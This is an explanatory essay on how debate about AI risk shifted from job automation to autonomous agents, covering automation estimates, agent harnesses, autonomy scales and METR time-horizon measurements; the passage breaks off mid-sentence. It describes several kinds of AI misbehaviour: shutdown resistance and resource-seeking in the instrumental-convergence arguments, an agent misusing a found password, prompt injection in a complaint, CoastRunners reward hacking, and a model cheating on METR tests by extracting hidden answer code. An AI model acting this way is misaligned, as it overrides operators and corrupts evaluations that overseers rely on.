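# How the debate about AI risk moved from jobs to long-running autonomous agents

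## What is an AI agent, and how does worry about agents differ from worry about jobs?

For most of the 2010s, public debate about the risks of artificial intelligence was largely about which jobs machines would take over, and how soon. Attention began shifting to AI agents in 2023, and shifted sharply in 2026. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal with limited human direction, choosing and carrying out a series of actions with tools such as a browser or a code editor.

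An agent can act without a person approving each step, whereas a chatbot typically produces text for a person to use. For example, a clerk at an online shop pastes a complaint about a late parcel into a chatbot, which drafts an email. The clerk reads the draft, changes a line and sends it. At another shop, the manager connects an agent to the mailbox, the order records and the refund system, and tells it to clear the backlog of complaints. For six hours the agent reads files, sends messages and changes records. Nobody checks most of this before it takes effect, so a customer can receive a bad email that a clerk could have corrected in a draft.

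### The agent loop

Both shops may well be using the same large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to produce more text. What differs is the software around the model, which developers call a harness or scaffolding. An engineer at OpenAI, Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out how that software works in Codex, the company's coding agent. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, documents almost the same cycle for its own coding agent, Claude Code:

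1. A person states a goal. The harness puts it into a prompt, together with standing instructions and a list of the tools on offer.
2. The model processes the prompt and produces either a final message or a request to use a tool ("look up this order").
3. The harness runs the tool. The model itself only ever produces the request.
4. The harness adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole thing back to the model.
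5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model produces a message with no tool request in it. Control then returns to the person.

In Anthropic's worked example, a user asks a model to fix the failing tests in one file of a program. On the first pass, the model requests a test run, and three tests fail. On the second, it requests to read two files. On the third, it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which pass. On the fourth, it reports that the bug is gone. The user wrote one sentence and specified none of the steps. This distinguishes an agent from ordinary automation, in which a programmer sets the sequence beforehand.

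Real sessions run longer than this. Bolin notes that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls before it returns to the user. *TraceDance* (2026), a system for building tests of agent behaviour, draws on recordings of everyday use. In those recordings, Claude Code sessions averaged 52.4 tool calls and 5.8 user-written messages, or about nine tool calls per message. In sessions with OpenClaw, another agent program, users wrote fewer than a third of the incoming messages. The harness generated the rest, including scheduled "heartbeats" that restart the model with no person present.

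Developers can cap the number of passes or the money spent. Anthropic warns that without a cap, an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can run for a long time. Developers can also block particular tools. A blocked tool call does not by itself end the run, because the harness returns the refusal to the model like any other result, and Claude then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

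Tools turn a model's text into actions. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the changed code on the user's machine, with the closing message mainly signalling that the work is over. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "action space" to mean an agent's tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with. An agent that can read the shop's order records has a small action space. Giving the same model access to the refund system enlarges that space, because it can then spend the shop's money.

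An agent's memory can be short-term or long-term. Short-term memory is the growing prompt, which holds every earlier request and result. The context window limits its length, and when a session nears that limit, the harness replaces older material with a summary. Anthropic cautions that specific instructions from early in the session may be lost, and advises developers to keep lasting rules in a file that the harness adds to every request. For example, if the shop's manager typed "ask me before any refund over £50" at nine in the morning, the prompt might no longer include that rule by lunchtime. For long-term memory, the programmer Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, considers the most promising method to be an extra set of tools that let an agent save notes and read them in a later session.

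### Degrees of autonomy, and a word without a fixed meaning

Autonomy is how much an agent decides and does without a person approving each step. The shop's agent could ask for approval before every refund, only before large ones, or never, with the same model and tools in each case.

Researchers have proposed several scales for AI agents, but they measure somewhat different things. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) runs from a system that can do a single automated task to one that performs all tasks without oversight, and notes that the field has no standard way of measuring where an agent falls. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades agents by what is left for the user to do. On the scale in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent must recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand over to a person to reach level 3. The agents in that study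 sent email, ran commands and managed files, but could not reliably recognise their limits and hand over, so the paper puts them at level 2 despite their practical power.

What an agent can do and what its owner lets it do are separate questions. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) bases a governance scheme on this distinction, in which an assessment of the agent's ability informs but does not settle the decision about how much autonomy to allow. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that people cede more control as a system becomes more autonomous, whatever its ability.

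Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence of how much autonomy people grant agents. Claude Code asks its user to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of the agent's stretches of work, compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That seems plausible, although this kind of supervision only works while somebody is watching.

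The same data put the six-hour example in proportion. The median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds. Only at the 99.9th percentile did it reach 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes some three months earlier. These are interactive sessions with one company's coding product in late 2025 and early 2026, so they say little about agents that run unattended; Anthropic itself mentions systems of several agents that work for hours. (Running time is also a different quantity from the "time horizon", which measures how long a task would take a skilled person.)

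Computer scientists have used the word "agent" in disparate ways since the 1970s, according to Lassiter and Bent's *Defining AI Agents* (2026). They set two current company definitions side by side. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools. Willison gathered 211 definitions from readers before settling on his own, which is that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

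Which systems count as agents depends on the definition. In its study of agent use, Anthropic counted as an agent any AI system with tools that let it take actions. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, also requires lasting memory, multi-step plans and freedom to act without approval at each step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts only systems that act with "little to no human oversight". A shop's AI system that seeks permission for every refund is an agent under Anthropic's definition but not under the other two. Lassiter and Bent want explicit criteria for what qualifies as an agent, and complain that writers often confuse whether a system is an agent with how agent-like it is. They group the existing tests under five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over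 time.

Willison found that business people without a technical background often use "agent" to mean a replacement for a member of staff. People who use the word this way and worry about agents are worrying about jobs. In September 2025 Willison dismissed such agents as science fiction, arguing that software cannot be held accountable.

### Two worries, and misuse

The worry about jobs is that AI works as intended and people lose income or standing. Suppose the shop's agent clears the backlog without a mistake, leaving two clerks with nothing to do. Economists would study the employment effects, meaning changes to the number, pay or content of jobs. A better agent might well make those effects larger.

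The worry about agents is that they will take unsanctioned actions, meaning actions their operator did not ask for or had forbidden. For example, an agent might grant every refund because that is the quickest way to close complaints, or find a password in an old email and use it to open the payroll system.

Unsanctioned action is often confused with misalignment and loss of control. Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It is one possible cause of an unsanctioned action, but a misread record or a lost instruction can produce the same refund, and you can't tell which it was from the refund alone. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a loss of control scenario in its glossary as one in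 which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". If the manager notices the refunds at noon, switches the agent off and reverses the payments, the agent has taken unsanctioned action, but there has been no loss of control.

Bengio and colleagues, whose report drew on more than 100 experts, put the two worries in different categories. They class effects on the labour market as "systemic risks", which arise from the way AI changes organisations and society. They place loss of control under "malfunctions", where a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended. A fair test for telling the two apart is whether the system did what somebody wanted.

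Misuse is harm that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause, and that test gives different answers depending on whose wishes are considered. A fraudster who has an agent write to ten thousand pensioners gets what he asked for, but the developer may have forbidden it and the pensioners never agreed to it. Misuse doesn't require an agent, since a chatbot can draft the same letter for the fraudster to send himself. Some cases involve both misuse and an unsanctioned action. If a customer hides an instruction in a complaint and the shop's agent obeys it and pays out, the customer has misused the agent, and the agent has made a payment the manager didn't sanction.

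Each worry comes with a frame, a way of describing a problem that determines what counts as the harm, what caused it, who is responsible and what the remedy is. If the shop example is described as a story about work, the harm is two lost wages, the cause is the manager's decision to automate, and the remedy might be retraining or income support. If it is described as a story about control, the harm is money that left the account without permission. The cause is then the agent and its access, and the remedy is testing, narrower permissions and a reliable way to stop the agent. Both descriptions can be true of the same events, but a politician who has heard only one will probably consider only its remedies.

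### What "the debate shifted" can mean

The statement that the debate moved from jobs to agents can carry at least three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim, about volume, is that people say more about agents than they used to. Counting articles or speeches would test it. A stronger claim, about share, is that agents take up a larger part of everything said about AI risk, and testing it also requires a count of that whole discussion. The claim about ranking is that people now consider agents a bigger problem than jobs. No count of articles can establish that, because it measures what newspapers print rather than what readers fear.

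Coverage of agents can grow in volume without growing as a share, and it can grow in both without replacing coverage of jobs. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 articles on AI and jobs and 10 on agents in one year, then 300 and 60 the next. Articles on agents have increased sixfold and their share has risen from 9% to 17%, but articles on jobs have tripled. If the newspaper had instead printed 300 and 20 in the second year, coverage of agents would have doubled while its share fell to 6%. In neither case has concern about agents replaced concern about jobs. That would require concern about jobs to shrink, which a falling share can't establish when total coverage is growing.

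Because the vocabulary is unsettled, a search for the word "agent" will pick up stories about software that replaces support staff, which are about jobs, and miss stories about a "rogue AI" that never use the word. When pollsters ask separately about jobs and about AI getting out of control, the answers can show concern rising about both without showing which worry people put first. To find that out, pollsters have to ask people to choose, or at least put both questions to the same people in comparable words.

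## What did people fear from AI before agents were in use?

Fear that machines will take people's work is centuries older than AI. Frey and Osborne (2013) recount in *The Future of Employment* that William Lee invented a stocking-knitting machine in 1589, and that Elizabeth I refused him a patent because she expected the machine to make beggars of her subjects. They also estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation, a figure that did much to start the modern debate about automation and jobs.

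### How 47% became 9%

Frey and Osborne started with a US government database that describes each occupation's tasks and skills. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 of its 702 occupations by hand, choosing the ones they felt surest about. They gave an occupation a 1 if the best equipment of the day could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise.

They scored the remaining occupations with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. They judged that machines were bad at handling objects in cluttered surroundings, at creative work and at dealing with people, so they picked nine ratings from the database that bear on these weaknesses, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. They trained the classifier to predict their 70 labels from these ratings, then used it to give each of the 702 occupations a probability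 of being automatable. The occupations above 0.7, which they counted as high risk, employed 47% of the workers in the data.

As a check, Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on half of the labels and had it predict the other half. It scored nearly 0.9, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. This is good evidence that the researchers had labelled the jobs consistently, but not that they had labelled them correctly, since nobody had yet automated most of these jobs. The classifier also overrode some of the labels it learned from. For instance, the researchers had labelled waiters as not automatable, but the classifier put their probability of automation at 0.94, which is in the high-risk group. Frey and Osborne regard such corrections as a strength because they smooth out likely mistakes. Someone who trusts the experts more than the nine ratings might see the corrections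 as a weakness.

Frey and Osborne's claim was more modest than its reputation. They wrote that machines could potentially do these jobs after "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and they did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually be lost.

In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) objected to measuring risk by occupation. They argued that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations, and that people with the same job title often do quite different work. Using an international survey that asks individuals what they do at work, they estimated how American respondents' tasks, along with characteristics such as education and income, relate to Frey and Osborne's probabilities. They then used that relationship to give each worker a separate score. Only 9% of American workers scored 0.7 or more. The average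 share across 21 countries was also 9%, with individual countries ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

Bookkeeping clerks illustrate the difference between the two methods. They were not among the 70 hand-labelled occupations, so their score in the Oxford study came entirely from the classifier, which used the nine ratings for the occupation as a whole and gave it 0.98. The study therefore included every bookkeeping clerk in the country in the 47%. Arntz and colleagues point out that only 24% of these clerks do their job without any group work or face-to-face contact. The other 76% spend at least part of their time on tasks that machines did badly.

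Imagine an office with 100 such clerks. By Frey and Osborne's method, all 100 are at high risk. By the task method, a clerk who enters invoices alone all day might score close to the top, while a colleague who spends her mornings settling disputes with suppliers scores lower, perhaps below 0.7, and drops out of the count. (The 24% comes from a separate survey and is not itself the share of clerks at high risk.)

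The 9% figure also has problems. It depends on the Oxford judgements, because Arntz and colleagues fitted their model to Frey and Osborne's probabilities. The survey also recorded occupations only in broad groups, so they had to estimate which of several probabilities applied to each person. Such a model tends to pull scores towards the middle, and a worker whose score falls from 0.75 to 0.65 is no longer counted as high-risk, even though little has changed. Some of the drop from 47% to 9% probably reflects this smoothing, and some reflects real variety within jobs.

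### How the forecasts have fared

Neither study forecast job losses, so it is hard to judge them against what happened later. Arntz and colleagues give three reasons why a job "at risk" may survive: firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks, and new technology creates demand for labour elsewhere.

The 47% figure was wrong if read as a prediction that half the country would be out of work within ten years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 137 million people on US payrolls in September 2013 and about 155 million in the spring of 2023, when unemployment was around 3.5%. The number of heavy truck drivers, whose work Frey and Osborne gave a 0.79 probability of automation, rose from about 1.7 million in 2015 to about 2 million in 2023. The number of bookkeeping clerks fell, but roughly 1.5 million people still did that work.

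If the estimate is read as a claim about what machines could do within "a decade or two", it can't be settled until 2033. The list of things machines would find hard has arguably held up worst. Frey and Osborne thought it unlikely that highly creative occupations would be automated in the coming decades, and they noted that chat programs still could not pass for human even in plain text. By the end of 2022, image generators and ChatGPT were in wide use. The obstacle to automating creative work had weakened much sooner than they expected, although producing a passable illustration is still far from replacing an illustrator.

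### From estimates to policy

In December 2016, the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* cited estimates that 9% to 47% of jobs would be threatened over the next decade or two. For comparison, it noted that shrinking and closing businesses already eliminated about 6% of US jobs every three months, while other businesses created slightly more.

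The White House report *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* was mainly concerned with which workers would lose out. Using Oxford researchers' estimates of how likely each occupation was to be automated, it calculated that 83% of jobs paying less than $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, against 4% of jobs paying more than $40. It therefore treated automation largely as a problem of inequality that institutions could ease or worsen. It proposed more early education and job training, stronger unemployment insurance, and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse-paid job. If displacement turned out to be large, it recommended that the government also consider job creation schemes.

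"Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy" used driving as its detailed example. Using a version of the task method, it estimated that automated vehicles threatened or would substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million existing jobs. It put the share of jobs at stake at 80% to 100% for heavy truck drivers, but only 30% to 40% for school bus drivers, because somebody still has to look after the children. The total leaves out any new jobs, and the report warned that the changes might take years or decades.

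### What a language model could speed up

When language models arrived, economists had to score jobs again. In *GPTs are GPTs*, published in March 2023, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues called a task "exposed" if a language model, or software built on one, would let a person finish it in half the time or less at the same quality. This was a narrower question than earlier studies had asked.

Human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, sorted the tasks in the same US database into three groups: those exposed to a chatbot alone, those that would be exposed only if someone built more software around the model, and those not exposed. The main measure gives tasks that need extra software half weight, to reflect the cost of building it. For example, if an occupation has ten equally important tasks, of which two are exposed to a chatbot alone and four more would need extra software, its exposure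 is (2 + 0.5 × 4) / 10, or 40%.

On this measure, around 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. The 80% and the earlier 47% measure different things, though newspaper readers could easily mistake one for an increase on the other. Eloundou and colleagues state that exposure does not distinguish between helping workers and displacing them. A bookkeeper who closes the monthly accounts in half the time might take on more clients, go home early or lose her job, and her exposure would be the same in each case.

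Frey and Osborne had found that risk fell steeply as pay and education rose, but the later study found that exposure to language models tended to rise with pay. Occupations that depend on writing and programming were among the more exposed. That group included people who write about AI for a living, which may have influenced how the subject was covered, though the study has no evidence on that.

By the human ratings, only 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to a language model alone. Fully counting other generative models and the software built around them raised that figure to as much as 49%. The harness that turns a model into an agent is software of this kind, so research on AI and jobs had already found that exposure depended a good deal on what people built around the model.

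These are judgements about potential, made by people who knew language models well but mostly did not do the jobs they were judging. Eloundou and colleagues admit some results are odd, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

### The older argument about goals

A much smaller group worried that people would lose control of machines. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, worried about both this and job losses. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he warned that automatic factories would bring unemployment worse than that of the 1930s. In a 1960 article in *Science*, he considered machines that act too fast for people to intervene. He wrote that anyone who uses such a machine had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

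Researchers now call this problem misalignment. In Wiener's version, the machine only has to be quick and hard to interrupt, even if it is not especially clever.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine could improve its own design, and that repeated improvements would soon take it well beyond human ability. He called this an "intelligence explosion". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces the idea to him. The Singularity Institute, where several of them worked, existed to reduce the risk of such an explosion causing a catastrophe.

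In a 2008 paper called *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a more specific account of how AI could become dangerous. He argued that unless its designers took care, a sufficiently capable chess-playing robot, for example, would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety.

Suppose a robot has the goal of winning chess games and chooses whatever actions it expects will best achieve that goal. Staying on serves the goal, because the robot can't win games while it is switched off. Preventing people from changing the goal serves it too, because a robot with a different goal would stop trying to win at chess. More computing power would help it find better moves, and money would buy more computing power. Nobody has to program these subgoals, because they follow from the original goal and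 the ability to plan. Almost any other goal would produce much the same subgoals.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this claim "instrumental convergence" and made it central to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He paired it with the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The argument depends on both, because without orthogonality one might hope that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be wise enough to see that its goal was foolish.

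In Bostrom's best-known example, a factory AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible converts first the Earth and then large parts of the universe into paperclips. In another, an AI told to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, turns the Solar System into computing equipment. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, an assessment by the charity evaluator GiveWell, calls these specific scenarios unlikely but uses them to illustrate a more general failure, in which an advanced system with a harmless-looking goal seeks resources at people's expense.

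Critics disputed different parts of this argument. Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote in 2019 that the drive to dominate is a product of evolution and does not come from intelligence. That is a fair reply to films about robot uprisings but a weaker one to Omohundro, whose chess robot gathers resources only because they help it win. The assumption that a system chooses its actions by a single fixed goal is probably easier to challenge. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, argued the same year that very capable AI might instead take the form of many separate services, each with a bounded task. If he was right, the reasoning about subgoals would apply to few of the systems companies build.

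Others thought the concern was premature. Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, compared it in 2015 to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Baum (2016) described one camp of experts that wanted action now because the catastrophe could be so large, and another that called the fear speculative and preferred to work on existing and near-future AI. He thought some measures could serve both camps. Even the people who took superintelligence most seriously did not present it as imminent. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) calls it a "speculative prospect" in its opening line.

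The US government sided with the sceptics. In October 2016, two months before its report on automation, the White House published a more general report on the future of AI. It describes a future in which machines escape human understanding and control, and notes that science fiction has long dwelt on the idea. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), quotes the report's conclusion that concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". The December report on automation put human-level general intelligence more than 20 years away. The government's policy response therefore focused on jobs rather than on the risk of losing control of AI.

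### Russell's proposal, and some early evidence

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, did much to make the argument respectable. His slides for the talk *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence* begin with the field's working assumption, "The more intelligent, the better". In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he argued that this is false as long as engineers build machines to pursue a fixed objective, because the engineers will sometimes get the objective wrong. He gave the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it is switched off and therefore has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

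His remedy was to make the machine uncertain about what people want. In the book's example, a robot is about to book a hotel for its owner, and the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. The robot can book at once, switch itself off, or propose the booking and let her switch the robot off if she objects.

- Booking at once is worth +10 on average.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
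- Proposing the booking means that she stops it in the 40% of cases where the value is negative. In the other 60%, the average value is +30, so this option is worth 0.6 × 30 = +18.

The robot therefore does best by leaving her in control of the switch. It benefits only because it is uncertain. If it were sure that the booking was worth +10, asking would gain it nothing. The example also assumes that the owner knows her own interests and can judge the proposal before it takes effect, which is harder if she has to judge hundreds of proposals in an afternoon.

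Most of this literature was argument, but a few experiments were relevant to it. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game called *CoastRunners* by rewarding it for points. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% higher than human players on average. This is a small example of Wiener's problem, since the points were a poor measure of what OpenAI wanted. It doesn't support the claim about subgoals, because the program didn't gather resources or resist anyone.

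Within AI safety research, jobs were never the main worry. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and their co-authors published the field's best-known research agenda of the period, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in 2016, the same year as the White House reports. The paper uses a cleaning robot as its running example and discusses how to stop it from knocking over a vase in its way, hiding a mess to earn its reward, or putting a wet mop in an electrical socket while it experiments. It doesn't discuss whether the robot would put human cleaners out of work. The claim that concern moved from jobs to autonomous systems therefore applies only to the public and political debate. Safety researchers had been working on autonomous systems all along, though few people were listening.

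### Bias, privacy and surveillance

Many people who worried about AI in the 2010s were concerned about software that courts, employers and police forces already used, not about jobs or runaway machines.

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined a program that scored criminal defendants in Florida on their likelihood of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45% of Black people and 23% of white people as higher risk. The company that made the program disputed the analysis, and statisticians then argued for years over which definition of fairness should apply. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

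Privacy became front-page news the same year, when it emerged that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. In 2019, San Francisco banned its police and other city agencies from using facial recognition. The White House had already urged universities, in an October 2016 report, to teach the privacy, ethics, security and safety implications of AI in their computer science courses, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Report on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's summary.

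These harms fit neither frame from the shop example. When a machine wrongly rates a defendant as dangerous, the harm comes from somebody relying on it when they should not have, rather than from a machine taking a job or getting out of control.

### Spring 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training more powerful systems for at least six months. Its signatories included Russell, Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI.

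The letter lists the old worries together. It asks whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones", develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace humans, and risk "loss of control of our civilization". It does not rank these fears, and it proposes a pause to address all of them.

Gebru and three other researchers, whose work the letter cited, published a reply within days. They accused the letter of dwelling on an imagined future while ignoring harms already happening, including worker exploitation, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies.

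The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a second statement on 30 May. Its single sentence of 22 words says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. The statement doesn't mention jobs. It also doesn't explain how extinction might come about, which presumably made it easier for so many people to sign. The Center's overview of catastrophic risks, published the following month, is more specific and lists malicious use, competitive races, organisational accidents and rogue AIs. Its section on competitive races includes mass unemployment, which might follow if companies feel compelled to automate faster than their rivals.

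## When did AI systems begin to carry out long tasks, and how is that length measured?

The public could first try AI agents in spring 2023, when they usually failed at anything long. By early 2026, some developers were running them for days. The main steps in between were:

- March and April 2023: AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two free programs, ran OpenAI's models in a loop in which the model wrote its own list of subtasks and worked through it.
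- March 2024: Devin, a coding agent from the start-up Cognition, had its own command line, code editor and browser.
- October 2024: Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer from screenshots, by clicking and typing, so it could use software made for people.
- January 2025: OpenAI's Operator offered consumers an agent that could use websites for them.
- February 2025: Claude Code worked directly on the files on a programmer's own machine.
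- May 2025: OpenAI's new Codex agent could work on several coding tasks at once on remote computers.
- July 2025: ChatGPT agent combined browsing, research and coding on one virtual computer, inside a chatbot that people already used.
- Early 2026: OpenClaw, a free program that spread quickly in January, ran continuously on its owner's machine and took instructions through messaging apps.
- February 2026: A researcher at Anthropic described how 16 copies of Claude had written a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run, over about two weeks.

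By September 2026, OpenAI was claiming in its marketing that GPT-6 Astra was "the world's best computer use model" and that customers could delegate tasks to it with greater confidence.

AutoGPT became known for getting stuck. A user might ask it to research a market and find it an hour later repeating the same web search. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence of what improved after that, based on failed runs by two OpenAI models. In 12 of 31 failures by a November 2023 version of GPT-4, the agent kept repeating an action that had not worked. This happened in only 2 of 32 failures by o1, which came out about a year later. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early. The comparison is rough because o1 had solved more of the easy tasks, so its failures were on harder ones.

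Kwa and colleagues did this work at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do on their own. They needed a measure of task length that didn't depend on how long the agent ran, since AutoGPT could run all night and achieve nothing, while a good agent may finish in ten minutes what takes a person two hours. METR therefore measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. It calls the length at which a model succeeds half the time the model's 50% time horizon.

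### How METR calculates a time horizon

1. METR assembles tasks that a computer can mark automatically. The original suite had 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Converting data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes about eight.
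2. Skilled people do the tasks against the clock. They have about five years' experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. For example, if two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours.
3. An agent attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.
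4. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's success rates. Human time goes on a logarithmic scale, so that going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from four to eight.
5. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR reads off an 80% horizon in the same way.

The curve has this formula:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person time t, and h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. The number β (beta) controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

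Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had horizons of 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80% on the original suite. These two figures are enough to find β. At 27 minutes the chance of success is 0.8, so (27/289)^β must equal 0.25, which makes β about 0.58. The formula then gives the chance of success at any other length:

- On a one-hour task, (60/289)^0.58 is about 0.40, so the chance is 1/1.40, or about 71%.
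- On an eight-hour task, (480/289)^0.58 is about 1.34, so the chance is 1/2.34, or about 43%.

Opus 4.5 would still complete a fair share of tasks well beyond its horizon, so the horizon is not a hard limit. The model would also fail more than a quarter of one-hour tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation publishes its chart, describes a 50% chance of success as something between completing every task half the time and always completing the same half of the tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

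The same page explains what counts as one task. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. METR's idea of a long task is closer to debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

### From four minutes to sixteen hours

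In January 2026, METR moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The first five rows below come from that update, and the last two came later.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
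| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

Each figure is uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from under three hours to just over twelve. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

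Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, between 2019 and early 2025. In its January update, METR (2026) gave a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year, respectively.

Forecasts depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. METR counts a working month as 167 hours. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the time horizon would reach a working month in July 2028 if it doubled every 196 days, or in February 2027 if it doubled every 89 days.

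The faster rates are based on fewer models and depend on the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old task suite and 131 on the new one, although the two sets of models mostly overlapped. The new tasks lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, making the trend between them steeper. In a note that METR (2026) published the same month, one of the paper's main authors gives most weight to the long-run rate of one doubling every six or seven months. But Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5 and had more than twice its horizon. That fits the faster rates better, though the wide error bars make any comparison of two models weak evidence.

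METR also had to correct its fitting procedure, which included a penalty on steep curves that made every curve a little too flat. For the strongest models, this put the point where the curve crosses 50% at too long a task length. METR removed the penalty on 3 March 2026, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about fourteen and a half hours to twelve. The first five figures in the table predate the correction, so the later ones among them are probably somewhat too high.

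In its account of the mistake, METR (2026) describes an experiment that shows how sensitive the highest time-horizon estimates have become. An analyst altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon was nine hours instead of twelve. The real model occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the curve has to be shallow to fit those failures. Without them, the curve can start higher and fall more steeply, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, which better reflects the improvement.

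### GPT-5.6 Sol, and the end of the series

In June 2026, METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy to get a better score. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

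The estimate depended on how METR (2026) treated those attempts:

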